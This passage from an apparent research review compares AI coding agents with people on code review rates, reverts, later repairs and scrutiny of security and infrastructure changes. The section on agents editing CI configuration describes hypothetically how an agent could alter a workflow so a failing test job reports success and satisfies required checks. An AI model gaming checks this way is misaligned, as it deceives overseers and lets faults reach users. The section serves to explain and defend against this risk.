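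Amplifying counts a review only if it comes from a person other than the author. By that standard, people reviewed 78.3% of Copilot's merged pull requests but only 33.3% of Claude Code's. The counting rule may explain part of this gap. Copilot works under its own account, so the developer who requested the change counts as an independent reviewer, while Claude Code often works under the developer's account, which makes that developer the author. The rule can't explain all the differences between agents, because Devin also has its own account and people reviewed only 41.7% of its changes. The figures for single agents are rough, since 230 pull requests spread over six agents average fewer than 40 each. Even the share reviewed across all six agents could plausibly be between 38% and 51%.

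Amplifying infers from a high merge rate and few reviews that the agent merges its own work, but a developer who merges the agent's changes without writing a review leaves the same record.

Differences in whom a study counts as a reviewer also help explain why Amplifying's share of unreviewed merges, 44.3%, is higher than the share of about 14% that Agarwal and colleagues found for early 2026. In their sample, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of its pull requests. The equivalent share for human-written changes was 21.5%. A study that doesn't count that developer as a reviewer will find far more unreviewed merges.

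The choice of projects affects the results just as much. Soualhi and Suleiman counted merges that nobody but the author had commented on or reviewed, ignoring bots. In June and July 2025, these made up 79% of agents' merges in AIDev but 49% in another collection, MOSAIC-3M, where Codex has a much smaller share.

Raida's figure of 78.9% depends on a broad definition of a reviewer. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests in AIDev. Since Codex wrote most of the pull requests in the dataset, few of the people in Raida's 78.9% can have submitted a formal review. Raida also used comments, commits and merge events to identify the people involved, so some of these "reviewers" may only have merged the change.

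Raida's figure is the most worrying of the three for separation of duties, because it means most changes never needed a second person. Many of these projects have no second person to ask. But Raida told Help Net Security that even in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in three months, most changes had a single reviewer (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*).

In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 9.6% of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes without any review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. That is too little time for anyone to have read much on GitHub, though the developer may have read the code before opening the pull request. Only 7 of the 316 repositories checked had a stated policy on agents' contributions, so whether anyone has to read the code usually depends on habit.

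### Reverts and later fixes

Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days, using all 33,596 agent pull requests and 4,027 by people. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, instead counted later pull requests that repaired a merged change within 30 days. The two measures rank the agents very differently:

| Author of the merged change | Reverted within 90 days | Repaired within 30 days |
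|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex's changes have the lowest revert rate, half that of people's changes, but the highest repair rate. The revert rate alone therefore understates how much trouble they cause.

Part of the explanation may be that some projects revert a bad change while others fix it with another change. Kraishan's count of reverts is also imprecise. For each pull request, the study searched the messages of later commits to the file it had changed most for signs of a revert. This appears to count a revert of any change to that file, including somebody else's. The resulting revert rate for people, 11.5%, is almost seven times the usual rate at Vercel.

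Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that later fixes to the same file often do not repair the agent's earlier change. They found such a fix for 22.9% of agents' merged changes, then used a language model, which they had checked against human judgements, to classify whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Only 4.5% of the changes had a fix classified as a repair.

Codex's low revert rate may also reflect the projects it worked in. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but those repositories contain only 9,750 agent pull requests. The revert rate for Codex is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other repositories. The same kind of selection bias makes Meta's safety figures hard to interpret.

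A low revert rate can also mean that faults went unnoticed, because a team can't revert a fault it hasn't found. The revert rate is 6% if 10% of changes are faulty and people find and revert 60% of the faults, but also if 20% are faulty and they find and revert 30%. Codex's pull requests had the fewest reverts and the fewest review records, so some faults may have been missed, but Codex may equally have had easier tasks or written better code. Kraishan's data can't separate these explanations.

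The comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is fairer because they also compared agents with people in the same repositories over the same period. In that comparison, the odds that a merged change needed a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (plausible range 1.1 to 2.4). Across all merged changes in that period, 3.7% of agents' changes needed a repair, compared with 2.3% of people's. These counts also depend on someone noticing the fault, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

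Of the repairs to agents' changes, the agent that made the change wrote 69.6% and people wrote 27.4%. Half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week. This somewhat supports the OpenAI product team's policy of merging quickly and fixing later, at least for faults that somebody finds.

The study also found that, within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a repair. An agent that makes many commits may be working on a harder problem or may not have understood it, so a team could set its gate to send such pull requests to a human reviewer even if the final version passes every test.

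Kraishan also measured later rework by counting further commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but nearly all of Claude Code's apparent advantage comes from the larger size of its changes. Its median pull request had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. Multiplying these medians gives about 2.5 later commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

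Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns that suggest security flaws, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The share was 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code, whose larger changes gave it more chances to include one. Per line of code, the differences were negligible. This kind of search can find an exposed password but not a missing permission check like the one on the invoice page, so it can't show that agents' code is safer overall.

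### Scrutiny of security-related changes

Siddiq and colleagues searched AIDev for security terms, read the 2,598 matching pull requests and found that 1,293 were about security. Reviewers seemed to treat these with more care. They merged 61.5% of the security-related pull requests that had reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The median time to a decision was almost four hours, against seven minutes for the others, and the security-related pull requests received more than twice as many comments.

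Size accounts for much of this. Siddiq and colleagues used the length of the description as a rough measure of size and sorted the pull requests into three groups:

| Length of description | Security-related, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Three quarters of the security-related pull requests have descriptions in the longest group, compared with 29% of the others. If the security-related pull requests had the same mix of description lengths as the others, their merge rate would be 76.8%, and the gap in merge rates would shrink from 15.8 percentage points to less than one. This adjustment may overcorrect, since an author may write a longer description because a change is sensitive.

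Reviewers still took longer over large security-related changes, with a median of 16.5 hours compared with 5.7 for other large changes. But being security-related did not guarantee a change a long review on GitHub. Half of Codex's security-related pull requests reached a decision within about four minutes, and 87% of those with a decision were merged. Many were small, with a typical description of 42 words, and developers may have read them in Codex beforehand.

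### Scrutiny of infrastructure changes

The evidence is less reassuring for changes to deployment infrastructure, the files that control how software is built, tested and released. Soualhi and Suleiman studied merged pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure, which made up about 4.5% of agents' merges. They matched each with a pull request from the same agent that changed only application code, in a similar language and with a similar number of application files.

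| Merged pull requests | Reviewed: application code only | Reviewed: with infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 52.5% | 36.2% |
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.5% | 53.1% |

Agents' changes that added infrastructure got more review than their other changes in one dataset and less in the other, MOSAIC-3M, where the drop comes from only 80 pairs and could be chance. Neither dataset shows the large increase in review that a team would want for code on the critical path. Between 43% and 56% of the agents' changes with infrastructure merged without any outside comment or review, and half of those merged within about half an hour. When people did get involved, the median time to merge was 15.6 hours in one dataset and 49.8 hours in the other.

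Soualhi and Suleiman then looked at 2,232 merged pull requests from outside contributors, who can't merge their own work. Other people had reviewed 82.7% of the human-written ones and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjusting for the size of the change and other differences, they report that the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests. The odds are the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed changes, about 4.8 to 1 for people and 1.7 to 1 for agents. The share of changes reviewed differs by much less, about 19 percentage points.

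This result covers all kinds of changes by outsiders, not just those to infrastructure. The study includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any that reviewers examined and refused. Someone with write access, or a bot acting for them, must have merged each change, but a maintainer who read a change carefully and merged it without comment looks the same in the data as one who didn't read it. Some of the "outsiders" may be bot accounts of agents that a maintainer had started, in which case the maintainer may have seen the work elsewhere.

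### When an agent edits the check that judges it

About three quarters of the agents' mixed changes touched the CI configuration. These edits are riskier than most because CI often runs the pull request's version of the configuration, so an agent's edit can affect whether its own pull request passes.

Suppose the web shop's rounding change had made a payment test fail. The agent could edit the workflow file so that the test job reports success whatever the tests find. The job would still run under its usual name, so it would satisfy the ruleset's required check. Accepting results only from the company's own CI app would not help, because the app would correctly report the outcome of the altered job. Once the change merges, the weakened check applies to every later pull request too, so one unread edit can let in many other faults.

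An agent can weaken the checks without intending to cheat, for example by running fewer tests to speed up CI or by removing a step that keeps failing for unrelated reasons. An attacker can also use an edited workflow to run commands on the machine that builds the software. If that machine holds passwords, the attacker may do damage before the change is merged.

Soualhi and Suleiman did not examine whether any of the unreviewed edits weakened a check, so their findings show only that harm was possible. They recommend turning off auto-merge for any pull request that touches infrastructure files and requiring approval from a person other than the author. The web shop's CODEOWNERS file already requires Robin's approval for changes to workflow files. The scripts that those workflows call also need protection, because an agent can disable a test there just as easily.

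### Pull requests that only agents reviewed

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared agents' pull requests by who had commented on them. Of the 281 reviewed only by reviewer agents, 45.2% were merged, against 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that reviewer agents should assist people, not replace them.

That may be good advice, but the merge rates don't establish it. Some of the difference comes from pull requests that were still open, which made up 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. Among those with a decision, 56% of the first group and 76% of the second were merged. People also choose which pull requests to comment on, so one without human comments may have gone both unreviewed and unmerged because nobody wanted it.

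The comparison also covers only pull requests with at least one comment on the code, so a reviewer agent that found no fault and wrote nothing doesn't appear. It excludes pull requests that a person formally approved or sent back for changes, because reviewer agents in the dataset only commented. Some of the "reviewer agents" were security scanners, and GitHub's own scanner accounts for 36 of the 98 pull requests in the first group that closed without merging.

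Chowdhury and Ferdous blame noisy comments for those 98 failures. They searched the comments for words about serious problems, such as crashes or security holes, and found that in 60% of the cases fewer than a third of the comments contained any. But they didn't run the same test on the pull requests that merged, and if the comments there were just as noisy, noise can't explain the difference.

Merge rate would be a weak measure of review quality even in a perfect comparison, because reviewers are supposed to stop bad changes. Suppose 30 out of 100 pull requests are faulty. A reviewer who accepts everything has a merge rate of 100% and lets in all 30 faulty ones. A careful reviewer who stops 24 of them and wrongly blocks 4 good changes has a lower merge rate, 72%, but lets in only 6 faulty ones.

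Projects also close pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code, such as someone else having already fixed the issue. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) mentions a study of 717 closed agent pull requests that found no visible reason for a third of the rejections. It also mentions a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that the merge was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards.

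How often developers act on the comments is a more informative measure. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a large study in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from reviewer agents, depending on the tool. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 46% of the internal reviewer's comments on Codex's work, so the quality of the tool matters.
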